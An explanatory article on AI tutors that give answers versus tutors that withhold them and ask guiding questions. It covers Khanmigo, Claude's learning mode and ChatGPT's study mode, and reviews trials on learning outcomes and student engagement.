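# AI tutors that give answers and AI tutors that make students think

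## How an answering tutor and a questioning tutor differ

An AI tutor is a computer program that helps a student with schoolwork by exchanging messages with them. Current AI tutors run on large language models, which have learned from large amounts of text to reply to almost any request in ordinary language. An answering tutor gives the solution, or a full explanation of it, when the student asks. A questioning tutor has instructions to withhold the solution and lead the student to it with questions and hints. Makers of questioning tutors often call them Socratic, after the Greek philosopher who taught by asking questions. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, is an answering tutor in its ordinary form. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that the team behind ChatGPT concedes people can use it as an "answer machine". Teachers and education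 researchers disagree about whether questioning tutors teach students more and whether students will put up with them.

### From the bare answer to the question

The two designs are the ends of a scale, and most real tutors move along it. Four points on the scale are the bare answer, the explanation, the hint and the question. A fence problem shows how they differ. A dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides x and y. One of the sides of length x has a 10-foot gate, which needs no fence. The student has to write an equation that connects x and y to the 500 feet. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) gave this problem to adults who could not yet set up equations of this type.

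The boundary of the yard is 2x + 2y feet long. The fence covers all of it except the 10 feet of gate, so the right equation is 2x + 2y - 10 = 500. Suppose that a student writes 2x + 2y = 500. That student knows how to find a perimeter and has overlooked the gate. A tutor could reply in any of these ways:

| Point on the scale | What the tutor might write next | What remains for the student to do |
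|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "The correct equation is 2x + 2y - 10 = 500." | Work out why, or just copy it |
| Explanation | "The boundary is 2x + 2y feet long. The gate takes up 10 of those feet and needs no fence, so the fence covers 2x + 2y - 10 feet, and that has to equal 500." | Follow the reasoning |
| Hint | "You have written down the whole distance round the yard. Think about what the gate does to the amount of fence." | Find the missing step and write it |
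| Question | "If you walked once round the yard, for how many feet would there be no fence beside you?" | Answer, then carry the answer into the equation |

An explanation can be the same for everybody, or it can be personal and add, for example, that this student has put a fence across the gate. Asher and colleagues compared both kinds of explanation with the bare answer and with a Socratic tutor, so their experiment covers most of the scale. Hints and questions are harder to tell apart. In one instructor's prompt in *PromptHive* (2024), a paper on writing instructions for teaching software, a hint is "a conceptual guide to approaching the question", while questions are used only to ask the student to solve one technical part. Both are scaffolding, temporary help that lets a student do a step they could not yet do alone.

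Asher and colleagues print a transcript in which a tutor's questions reveal a participant's misunderstanding. The participant began with x + 2y = 500, which leaves out one side. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant answered 2x + 2y. The tutor then asked how the gate changed the amount of fence. The participant again removed a whole side, saying "we don't need that side", because they took the gate to be as wide as the yard. When the tutor asked whether the gate filled the entire side or only a 10-foot section, the participant produced the right equation. A tutor that gave the equation after the first attempt would probably never have uncovered this misunderstanding.

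The same transcript also shows that the distinction between the two kinds of tutor is blurred in practice. The tutor's last question asked how to write the length of the side "if we only subtract the 10-foot opening", which is very nearly the missing step. It was also instructed to withhold the equation for only six replies, then state and explain it. It is still a questioning tutor because the student has to try, usually several times, before getting the answer.

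### Khanmigo, learning mode and study mode

Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and exercises, introduced its tutor Khanmigo in March 2023. In a TED talk that spring, its founder, Sal Khan, predicted that AI would bring the biggest positive transformation education had ever seen by giving every student on the planet a personal tutor. Chalkbeat later reported that Khan had called Khanmigo a "non-event" for most students. Khanmigo's first version was a chat that students could open alongside their exercises, and one of its earliest rules was not to give them the answer.

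Khan Academy has since softened that rule. In January 2025 it decided to rebuild both its site and the tutor, and in the following school year it tried the result on about 5,100 students in five American districts. THE Journal's *Khan Academy Revamps Platform for School Districts* (2025) described a Khanmigo embedded in the learning platform itself, with a full rollout to districts in 2026. According to Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*, Khanmigo is meant to encourage an attempt and offer gentle hints before a student submits an answer. After a wrong answer it can be more direct, walk through the work and explain what happened. The organisation reasons that a student who gets no clear correction may go on practising the mistake. So a student who has written nothing about the dog yard should get a hint, while one who has submitted 2x + 2y = 500 may now get something close to the explanation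 in the table. For the 2026 school year, Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* announced features, developed with Google's Gemini models, that help students work through mathematics and science visually.

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, launched its questioning tutor, called learning mode, on 2 April 2025 as part of a package for universities. The package's first partners were Northeastern University, the London School of Economics and Champlain College. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) gave sample questions the tutor would ask, such as "How would you approach this problem?" Daniela Amodei, who helps run the company, told Fortune (2025) that "Claude will not just write an essay for you".

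The instructions behind Claude's learning mode allow it to answer some requests directly. Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025) reproduces the set that Claude supplied for a calculus course. For conceptual questions and problem-solving, they tell Claude to ask leading questions, nudge the student gently after a mistake, and balance "pure Socratic dialogue and direct instruction". They forbid solving homework problems directly. But if the student asks for flashcards, a summary or a study guide, Claude is to produce it at once, without a string of preliminary questions. Whether Claude acts as a questioning tutor or an answering assistant therefore depends on how the student words the request.

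In August 2025 Anthropic opened learning mode to everyone who used Claude, as an option in a menu of styles. VentureBeat reported that the company had modified the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's messages, rather than training a separate model. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* noted that users could turn it off at any time. In the version for programmers, Claude would stop in the middle of a task and leave five to ten lines of code for the user to write. Anthropic has since been retiring the menu. Its *Styles are moving to skills* states that Learning remains available as a "skill", an add-on that the user has to find in a directory, install and then activate in a conversation. This takes more work than picking a style from a menu, so a student needs more motivation to use a questioning tutor.

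OpenAI introduced study mode for ChatGPT on 29 July 2025. It also runs the ordinary model with added instructions, which OpenAI wrote with teachers, scientists and specialists in pedagogy. According to *Introducing study mode* (2025), these instructions tell the model to use questions, hints and prompts for self-reflection "instead of providing answers outright", and to give quizzes and feedback. OpenAI accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" because this method allowed quick changes, and said it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later.

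Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* described a test by Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families. Its researchers asked ordinary ChatGPT about *To Kill a Mockingbird*, then told it to rewrite its reply as one paragraph with a few typos so that it would sound like a ninth-grade student. ChatGPT did so. Study mode, given the same instruction, declined to write the paragraph and offered to help shape one that the student had written. A student who disliked this reply could switch study mode off mid-conversation and ask again.

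By late 2026, study mode is available on every ChatGPT plan. OpenAI's help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, says that the mode "may sometimes provide a direct answer". Most users can still turn it off with a keystroke or a click, but OpenAI has begun to put it in front of students who did not choose it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for users under 18 that can redirect students to study mode when they appear to be trying to shortcut an assignment. Teenagers or their parents can also set "study hours", during which new conversations start in study mode. Some universities and other institutions with an education account can require the mode, in which case their students see no switch to turn it off, though the requirement does not cover every part of ChatGPT. People disagree about whether anyone should remove the switch.

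### How firmly the learning modes held back

A company's instructions describe what it wants its tutor to do, but the tutor may do something else. In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) manually tested Claude Sonnet 4 with learning mode, GPT-5 with study mode, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Guided Learning. They held dozens of conversations on subjects from simple quadratic equations to Latin and the physics of black holes.

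ChatGPT was the least firm and still gave away answers "with minimal prompting". When a student was confused, Claude and Gemini repeatedly rephrased or re-explained the problem and made little effort to find out where the confusion came from. With the dog yard, that would mean asking about the gate in new words while the student went on believing that the gate was a whole side. All three products spent almost no time finding out what the student already knew. They tended to offer about three options where an open question would have served better, and they wrote too much, increasingly so as a conversation went on. ChatGPT and Gemini usually ended each message with exactly one question, while Claude asked many at once.

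Perczel and colleagues blame these faults on how the models are trained. Companies train them to be helpful assistants, using examples from annotators who were asked to give complete replies in as few turns as possible. A teacher often needs to do the opposite. Instructions can counteract that training, but Perczel and colleagues suspect that instructions lose influence as a conversation grows and they make up a smaller share of the text the model is working from. This is plausible and fits OpenAI's own admission about inconsistency, but there is little evidence for it. Perczel and colleagues call their assessment informal and give no counts, so readers can't tell how often each fault occurred. Two of them run Polygence, a tutoring company, and the paper presents their own model as the remedy. The versions they tried are more than a year old. The tutor that found the misunderstanding about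 the gate ran on a later model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a short prompt and no special training for teaching, which suggests that instructions can achieve more than Perczel and colleagues allow. However, that was only one conversation, chosen as a sample.

### Measuring what a tutor teaches

None of this shows whether students learn more from one design than from the other. Measuring only assisted performance, which is how well a student does while the AI is available, can easily give the wrong result. A student who copies 2x + 2y - 10 = 500 from an answering tutor has perfect assisted performance on that problem but may have learned nothing. To measure learning, researchers need an unassisted test, which the student takes without AI. Asher and colleagues gave one after the practice session. It included a problem about a farm with 500 feet of fencing and gates on two sides, one 12 feet wide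 and the other 8 feet wide, for which the equation is 2x + 2y - 20 = 500. A student who had understood how to account for the gate in the first problem could solve this one, but a student who had only copied the equation would probably be stuck.

Researchers express the difference between two groups in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores in a group, so that they can compare tests with different scales. In the fence experiment, the SD on the questions closest to the practice problems was about 37 percentage points, so a 9-point gap between groups is 0.24 SD. For comparison, Asher and colleagues cite a review of 36 studies in which human tutoring raised scores by 0.32 SD. Hopes for AI tutors often come from a much larger effect, the 2 SD that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported for one-to-one tutoring in 1984.

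An intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered or assigned a tool, including on students who barely use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial of Khan Academy with Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The intention-to-treat effect was 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and the implied effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14 SD. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan calls the larger figure "the number I want to anchor on". A school deciding whether to buy the tool should look first at the smaller figure, since some of its own students will hardly use it. Both figures cover Khan Academy's exercises and its tutor together, so neither shows how much the questioning contributed.

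### What the case for questioning has to establish

Anyone who recommends a questioning tutor over an answering one makes three claims. The first is that withholding the answer helps learning. Students who had to find the missing 10 feet themselves must do better on an unassisted test than students who read the solution, and by enough to justify the extra time. The second is that students will engage. The participant in the transcript answered every question, but a student at home can type "idk", guess until something works, or open another chatbot, and unanswered questions teach nothing. The third is that overriding a request for the answer is justified. Test scores are relevant to this claim but can't settle it, because a student may have a good reason for wanting the solution now, such as checking finished work or studying a worked example before trying a similar problem. A company, school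 or parent that refuses has to show why its judgement should prevail over the student's.

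## Whether withholding the answer improves learning

The claim that withholding the answer helps learning combines two claims. The first is that students who can get solutions from an AI end up knowing less than if they had worked without it. The second is that a tutor's questions teach more than an answer or an explanation would. Evidence for one may have no bearing on the other. If access to answers reduced learning but questions added nothing, a school could get the same benefit by leaving AI out of the lesson.

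### Whether answers do harm

The best-known evidence of harm comes from high-school mathematics classes in Turkey. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) had nearly a thousand students practise with a plain chat interface to GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023), a version of GPT-4 that gave hints and withheld the solution, or only their textbook and notes. Practice grades were 48% higher with the plain chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the hint-giving version. All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as the group without AI.

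The 17% drop is equivalent to 0.19 SD, more than half the size of the gain that human tutoring usually brings. Bastani and colleagues attribute it to students using the chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. The plain chatbot would have looked successful if the study had measured only how students performed while using it.

The trial is weaker evidence for withholding. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the guarded tutor also included input from teachers, so withholding answers was not the only difference between the two chatbots. The teachers' input seems to have mattered, because the guarded tutor's students had much higher practice grades. If withholding had been the only difference, the students who could copy answers should have had the higher grades. Even with the teachers' input, the guarded tutor's students ended up doing about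 as well as classmates who had used a textbook.

Access to an ordinary chatbot improved test scores among students at Middlebury College in the United States. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT already open on their screens, while the other half could use only ordinary websites. On a five-question unassisted test immediately afterwards, the students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). On a ten-question test a week later, they scored 3.9 points higher (0.21 SD). These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the roughly one-third of students with access who never used the ChatGPT account.

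Both figures may overstate the gain. Students with access to AI were more likely to admit using forbidden help on the first test, and excluding everyone who admitted it lowers the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody reported breaking the rules on the second test, but the statistical evidence there is weaker. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The lasting effect could therefore be zero, but a loss like the one in Turkey is well outside the margin of error.

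Contractor and Reyes think the effect depends on what students use the chatbot for. A research assistant read the conversations and sorted the students who had used it for the task. Forty-six had only worked with it, for example by asking for explanations or for comments on their own writing. Seven had only used it to do the work for them, and 20 had done both. Graders rated the essays from the seven 1.5 SD above those from the group without AI, but the essays these students wrote unaided a week later were 0.14 SD below that group's. On the delayed test, the seven scored 0.24 SD below the group without AI, while the 46 scored 0.24 SD above it.

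This pattern fits the Turkish result, but it cannot show that delegating the essay caused the poor memory. Contractor and Reyes randomised access to AI, but the students chose how to use it. A student with little interest in carbon capture might both delegate the essay and forget the subject. Before the session, the seven had answered 43% of the questions correctly, against 27% for the 46, so they were not obviously weaker students. With only seven people, a gap of 0.24 SD could easily be due to chance. The sorting is also uncertain. When an AI model labelled the same conversations, the number of students who had only delegated rose from seven to 18.

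Better evidence comes from trials that randomly assign students to be steered towards one kind of use. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them the steering raised unassisted scores. Of those four, only the Turkish trial used a tutor that withheld answers. The other three gave students written guidance, gave them a structured series of prompts, or required them to take notes. So it may be possible to prevent copying without a tutor that withholds answers.

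The conditions at Middlebury also favoured learning. All students had the same amount of time, and each correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. The students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. At home, a student who gets a finished essay in one minute can stop there, and Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding from their trial that wider use of AI will raise learning overall. They also pooled 14 other trials that compared students with and without AI on unassisted tests and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, so harm does not look like the usual outcome. Those trials used tutors that give answers, tutors that ask questions, and other tools.

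An AI tutor that gives answers can harm learning when students use those answers in place of their own work. But these tutors can also explain, and the Middlebury students who asked for explanations seem to have learned from them.

### Whether questions do good

The fence experiment by Asher and colleagues most directly compares how much people learn from questions with how much they learn from answers or explanations. All 400 adults had to attempt each of three practice problems before they received any feedback, so the experiment tests what a tutor should do after a mistake, but not what happens when students can get the answer before trying.

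Asher and colleagues found that questioning taught more than explanations but took much longer. On three test problems that were harder versions of the practice problems, the questioned group scored 9 percentage points, or 0.24 SD, above the average of the two groups that read explanations. Before collecting any data, the researchers had registered a prediction that questioning would take much longer and teach no more than explanations.

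| Feedback after each attempt | Problems like those practised | Problem with a missing side | Problem combining several features | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
| General explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Personal explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Questions | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

The questioned group's 9-point advantage barely passes the usual statistical threshold, and it depends on averaging the two explanation groups. The personal explanations did worse than the general one, though not reliably. The questioned group led the general-explanation group by 6 points, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 100 people in each group. It led the group given only the correct answer by 13 points, or about 0.35 SD. This is the largest gap in the column, but Asher and colleagues did not plan that comparison or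 test it separately. They had also predicted that explanations would beat the correct answer alone, but found no reliable difference.

The advantage disappeared on less familiar problems. The session had not taught anyone how to handle a fence with a missing side, and all four groups did about equally well on that problem. On the hardest problem, which combined missing sides, a gate and different costs per foot, the group that had seen only correct answers had the highest average, though again the differences could be chance. Questioning seems to have taught people how to solve the kinds of problem they had practised, but not how to set up equations more generally. The test came minutes after the practice, so it didn't measure whether even this gain lasted.

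The questioned group also spent about six minutes longer than the other groups, which got through three problems in about seven minutes. With that extra time, the other groups could have done nearly three more problems with feedback. Asher and colleagues leave open whether this would have let them catch up. They predict that questioning would still work better for students with large gaps in their knowledge, because explanations may overwhelm them. A teacher with a fixed lesson hour needs to know whether they are right. It is also unclear how much the questions themselves contributed, since only the questioned group got to try again after a mistake, which a program without AI could also offer.

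The evidence from programming points slightly the other way. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly assigned 132 students on an introductory Python course to one of four AI assistants. Two asked only questions, and two gave brief, direct explanations. In each pair, one assistant had access to the problem and the student's code, while the other had access only to the chat. None of the four was meant to write a complete solution, so the trial compares questions with short explanations, not with full answers.

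One task was to repair a function that adds up the numbers around a cell in a 10-by-10 grid. The function fails near the edge because it looks for cells that do not exist. Afterwards the students had to identify the fault again and explain their repair. Among students who had received direct explanations, 67% showed full understanding if the assistant could see their work and 61% if it could not. Among those who had received questions, 48% did if the assistant could see their work and 50% if it could not. Eastwood and colleagues could not distinguish these differences from chance, and they tested understanding of only one fault. Still, the result does not support the idea that questions produce deeper understanding than a short explanation, and the questions were no more effective when the assistant could see the student's work.

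Contractor and Reyes summarise two more trials relevant to this claim. Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave programming students in Munich a 90-minute exercise with a tutor that offered scaffolding, with ordinary ChatGPT or with no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither learned more. In Berlin, Fischer and colleagues (2025) delayed access to the whole tutor instead of just the answer. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout a session on economics scored 0.34 SD above students with only the textbook. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes first scored 0.13 SD above the textbook group, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

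*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) gives early results from OpenAI's own randomised trial of study mode, with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Two groups used different versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes, while a control group used Google Search and YouTube with Google's AI summaries switched off. In microeconomics, the students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group (for example, 69 marks instead of 60). In neuroscience their scores were also higher, but not by enough to rule out chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time.

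These results suggest that study mode can be better than studying without AI, at least in one subject. They do not show that it is better than ordinary ChatGPT, because no group used ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI could have added such a group to test the feature that distinguishes study mode from its main product. A tutor that gives answers might have raised the microeconomics scores just as much, as ordinary chatbots did at Middlebury.

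In a much larger study under way in Estonia, OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and researchers at Stanford to follow nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. Fàbregas Gomis (2026), in *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes*, describes the Estonian tool as a ChatGPT that asks questions, which upper-secondary students have tried in a pilot. OpenAI's November 2026 report on its work with governments has no measured learning results yet, according to a Korean summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026). The report gives a satisfaction score for the Estonian students' learning app of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents, but OpenAI cautions that satisfaction is not evidence of learning. The large sample will make small effects easier to detect. But unless some of the students get a tutor that gives answers, the study can't settle whether asking questions helps students learn, and OpenAI's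 announcement does not describe the comparison group.

Other trials also lack this comparison. The Tennessee trial tested Khanmigo together with Khan Academy's exercises. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial that compared a human-supervised Socratic AI tutor with human tutors and with pre-written help. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that AI tools designed by instructors improved learning, but some of the tools question students and others explain.

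### The objection that beginners need explanations

Long before today's chatbots, some researchers doubted that questioning suits beginners. Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006) that beginners learn more from explicit guidance than from having to find things out. People can hold only a few new things in mind at once, they reasoned, so a beginner who is searching for a solution has little capacity left for learning the method. A worked solution removes the search. As people learn more they need less guidance, and by then questions may serve them better.

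The worry with AI tutors is that a student who cannot solve the original problem will not be able to answer the tutor's questions about it either. Asher and colleagues describe this as "replacing one unanswerable question with a series of them". Someone who does not know what a perimeter is gains nothing from being asked how the gate changes it. There is also evidence that AI explanations can teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 experiment with 274 participants, in which people who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help.

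This objection does not support giving students bare answers to copy. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark want beginners to study the reasoning, so the Turkish result does not count against their view. The fence experiment is a more serious problem for it, because everyone in that experiment had failed an entry problem, yet explanations did no better than bare answers. The benefit of questioning also did not depend reliably on how much people knew at the start, but the sample included only beginners, so such a pattern would have been hard to detect.

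However, the questioning tutor in that experiment also explained. When a participant reached the right equation, it confirmed the answer and briefly said why it was correct. It guided people to the right equation after 131 of their 206 mistakes, and it had instructions to eventually explain the equation after the other 75. Participants got a chance to work the problem out and then an explanation, which is much more help than the minimal guidance that Kirschner, Sweller and Clark criticized. The questioning assistants in the Python trial had instructions never to give a direct answer, and their students did no better than those who got short explanations. The two trials differ in subject, participants and AI model, so this contrast is only suggestive.

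Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study computer tutors, describe an "assistance dilemma", in which too much help takes away the practice students learn from and too little leaves them stuck. The right amount depends on what a student already knows, so no fixed rule about answers will suit everyone. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* that reviews of this research recommend offering the answer as a final hint, so that a stuck student can move on. They also cite work on "productive failure", in which students try a problem before being taught the method. The attempt helps only if it is followed by instruction that draws together what the students tried.

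Hou and colleagues built a programming tutor on this principle. It divides a task into decisions and gives more help with a decision each time the student makes no progress. For the dog yard, it might first point to the gate, then give a narrower hint, then offer a contrasting case such as a yard with one side completely open. If none of that worked, it would supply the missing step and move on to the next decision. As soon as the student made progress, it would go back to the lightest help.

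In the study, 131 adults used this tutor, an answering assistant and a tutor that only asked questions, on different Python tasks. The study measured how they worked, not what they could do afterwards without AI, so whether the gradual tutor teaches more remains untested. The gradual tutor could release the answer step by step, and it gave the full answer in one session in sixteen, while the tutor instructed never to give the answer did so in about one in six.

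## Whether students engage with a tutor that asks questions

Participants in the fence experiment met the tutor after every attempt, so they could hardly avoid its questions. In an ordinary classroom, students can ignore a tutor, and many do. They may never try it, try it once but not return to it when stuck, or return to it but do no reasoning. The number of students who have access to a tutor, or who have tried one, may therefore be much higher than the number who think a problem through with it.

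Carly Robinson of Stanford University led a study of an AI tutor that many students never logged on to. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson said that "having access to this AI tutor isn't the same as using it". The students used it too little for the researchers to tell whether it worked.

### The Tennessee trial

The trial by Oreopoulos and Low gave students scheduled time at school to use an AI tutor, so access was not the obstacle to engagement. Middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, who are behind in mathematics attend a remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, scheduled daily, in groups of about four to eight. In each of 18 schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The other grades continued their usual sessions,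 which included other mathematics software in 14 of the schools. Khan Academy set exercises at each student's level, based on their latest score on MAP, a test the district gives three times a year. The students had the first version of Khanmigo, the chat that withheld answers.

The overall gain of about 0.06 SD per school year came mainly from the second year, when the chosen grades gained 0.08 SD more than the others. In the first year the difference was 0.02 SD, which could easily be due to chance. Students also practised more in the second year, but the gap between the two years could be due to chance too, and the two-year average falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

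These intention-to-treat effects include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions and no longer used the program there. Khan prefers a figure of 0.14 SD, which adjusts for them. Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by dividing the second-year effect by the share of school terms that students in the chosen grades spent in the sessions, about 61%. The result is too high if students kept benefiting after they left. Khan describes it as the gain of students who stayed for the whole second year, but Oreopoulos and Low did not measure those students separately, because the ones who improve most tend to leave.

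All these figures come from MAP, whose scores also determine which exercises students get, so the practice may match that test unusually well. Tennessee's annual state test has no such link to Khan Academy, and the researchers registered it in advance as a second main outcome. As of the end of November 2026, Oreopoulos and Low had not added its results.

No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so Oreopoulos and Low use a separate study of Khan Academy practice without AI to judge what the tutor added. That study found an average gain of about 0.005 SD per hour of practice, and 0.009 SD in classrooms where practice most efficiently led to mastered skills. In Tennessee the gain was about 0.007 SD per hour, so the exercises alone could account for all of it. But the margin of error on the Tennessee figure runs from about zero to 0.015 SD, so the tutor could also have contributed a sizeable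 part. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) therefore overstates the evidence in reporting that the tutor "didn't add anything".

Oreopoulos and Low also found that, among students who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills gained more on the test. When they compared students who had mastered the same number of skills, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did not gain more. However, this comparison would hide any benefit that came from Khanmigo helping students master skills.

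### From trying Khanmigo to reasoning with it

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 students to their exercises. Of these students, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent a message on only a third of the days they practised and on 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. The tenth of students who used Khanmigo most sent messages on at least half of such exercises, and the tenth who used it least did so on fewer than 4%.

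Some mistakes are slips that a student can correct alone, and students could also ask the adult who led the group, so the 17% does not mean that students were stuck and refused help the rest of the time. Barshay reports that students largely stopped using Khanmigo when it refused to give answers, but Oreopoulos and Low do not report what students did after a refusal. Among students still in the remedial sessions, chats held steady at about 2.6 a week through the second year, while practice time rose from 42 to 48 minutes a week.

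The researchers sorted the messages into five types. Apart from the suggested prompt, the examples are their paraphrases of what students wrote.

| Type of message | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short reply to Khanmigo's question, without explanation | 39.4% | "10, 6" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
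| Low effort, including requests for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off task | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

Only about one message in seven contained a question about mathematics or any reasoning. The short replies, which Oreopoulos and Low call "bare answers", are harder to interpret. They may show minimal effort, but Oreopoulos and Low point out that a questioning tutor asks for such replies. When the tutor in the fence experiment asked for the perimeter without a gate, the participant answered 2x + 2y. That would probably count as a bare answer, although it was a necessary step towards the right equation. The share of messages with some mathematical thought behind them could therefore be anywhere from 14.5% to 54%.

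Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* gives a much lower figure than 96%: only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. Both figures can be right because they count different students and different behaviour. The Tennessee students had regular sessions set aside for Khan Academy, and one message or click in a whole school year was enough to count. Khan Academy's figure covers everyone with access, presumably including students who seldom open the site, and it does not define "engage", which may mean more than sending a single message. The Computer History Museum's *Sal Khan on AI + Education* (2025) reports from a talk by Khan that 80 to 85% of students "don't know how to ask questions or engage with Khanmigo", which leaves a similar share of 15 to 20%.

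### How students get round the questions

Students who open a chat can still avoid the tutor's guidance. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, used an AI model to classify students' messages in 500 conversations from university science and computing courses. Most conversations were with tools that teachers had set up to guide students. Kobler and colleagues report that 49.0% ignored guidance, 20.8% reworded their request to avoid it and 18.3% asked directly for the answer.

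Those percentages probably describe how students avoided guidance when they did avoid it. They can hardly be shares of all replies to guidance, because Kobler and colleagues also calculated a resistance score, and it is too low. The score is 0 if students accept all guidance and 1 if they always demand the answer, and ignoring guidance counts as half. If nearly nine replies in ten had avoided the guidance, the score would have been at least 0.44, but it averaged about 0.23.

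Students in one biochemistry course resisted two AI tutors to very different degrees. The first gave answers when students pressed it and had a resistance score of 0.16. The second was instructed to ask only guiding questions until the student showed understanding, and it scored 0.33. Its strictness may have caused the extra resistance, but students also used it later in the semester, and about 60% of its use fell in a single exam week, when students have less patience for questions from any tutor.

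Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, compared chats from real courses with the collections of tutoring dialogues that researchers use to develop and test AI tutors. They scored students from -1, for those who always steered the chat, to +1, for those who always followed the tutor's lead. Students in the test collections averaged between 0.59 and 0.80. Real university students averaged 0.30 and 0.36 with two chatbots that guided them. Chats with an early Khan Academy tutor averaged 0.68, but those chats were selected to show effective use. In two of the four test collections, an AI model plays the student, so a company that relies on them could badly overestimate how often real students will follow the tutor's lead.

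Neagu and colleagues suggest that students bypass a chatbot's questions partly because doing so has no social consequences. Ignoring a human tutor's question is rude, and failing to answer it can be embarrassing, but nobody is watching when a student does either with a chatbot.

Students may ask for help to learn how to do a task (instrumental help-seeking) or just to get it done (executive help-seeking). A student who asks whether the gate changes the perimeter or only the amount of fence is probably seeking instrumental help. One who pastes in the whole problem and types "just give me the equation" is probably seeking executive help, which a tutor's questions only delay.

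Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing a tutor's guiding questions is not always bad for learning. A student may know which step is confusing and steer the chat towards it while the tutor is asking about something else. Another may have worked on the problem for hours and need a direct answer to make progress. Chat logs show what students asked for but seldom why, so counting the questions they avoided cannot measure how much learning they missed.

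### Why most students did not ask

*Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, a Chalkbeat story in the Star-Telegram, gives Khan's explanation for why the first Khanmigo was "a non-event" for many students. He compared it to walking into a class, sitting at the back and waiting for students to seek help, which he said some will do but most won't.

The Tennessee data give this explanation some support. In sessions where students made a mistake and messaged Khanmigo, they sent a median of three messages and an average of six and a half, so starting a conversation seems to have been harder than continuing it. But the students who started one may have been the keenest. When Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in use, so having to click to open it was probably not the main obstacle.

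Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, offers another reason: "Students aren't great at asking questions well." Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana, tried Khanmigo when it first came out but no longer uses it. She told Chalkbeat that it does not necessarily help students who have not engaged enough with the material to know what they are looking for. Her students were also frustrated that it made mistakes and would not give them the answer. Her superintendent was more positive and said that students had become much better at asking it questions.

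In *Three Questions on Questions*, education researcher Punya Mishra (2026) objects that DiCerbo is asking students for something they can only get by learning. Mishra argues that a good question picks out a gap in what a person knows, and that finding the gap already takes some understanding of the subject. The participant who thought the gate was as wide as the yard had no reason to ask how wide it was. Mishra points out that Socrates did not wait for well-formed questions. When Meno asked whether virtue can be taught, Socrates responded with smaller questions that exposed what Meno only thought he knew. On this view, the tutor's job is to find the confusion. Human tutors do this partly by noticing a blank stare, a pause, or a difference between what a student says and writes, none of which a text chatbot can observe.

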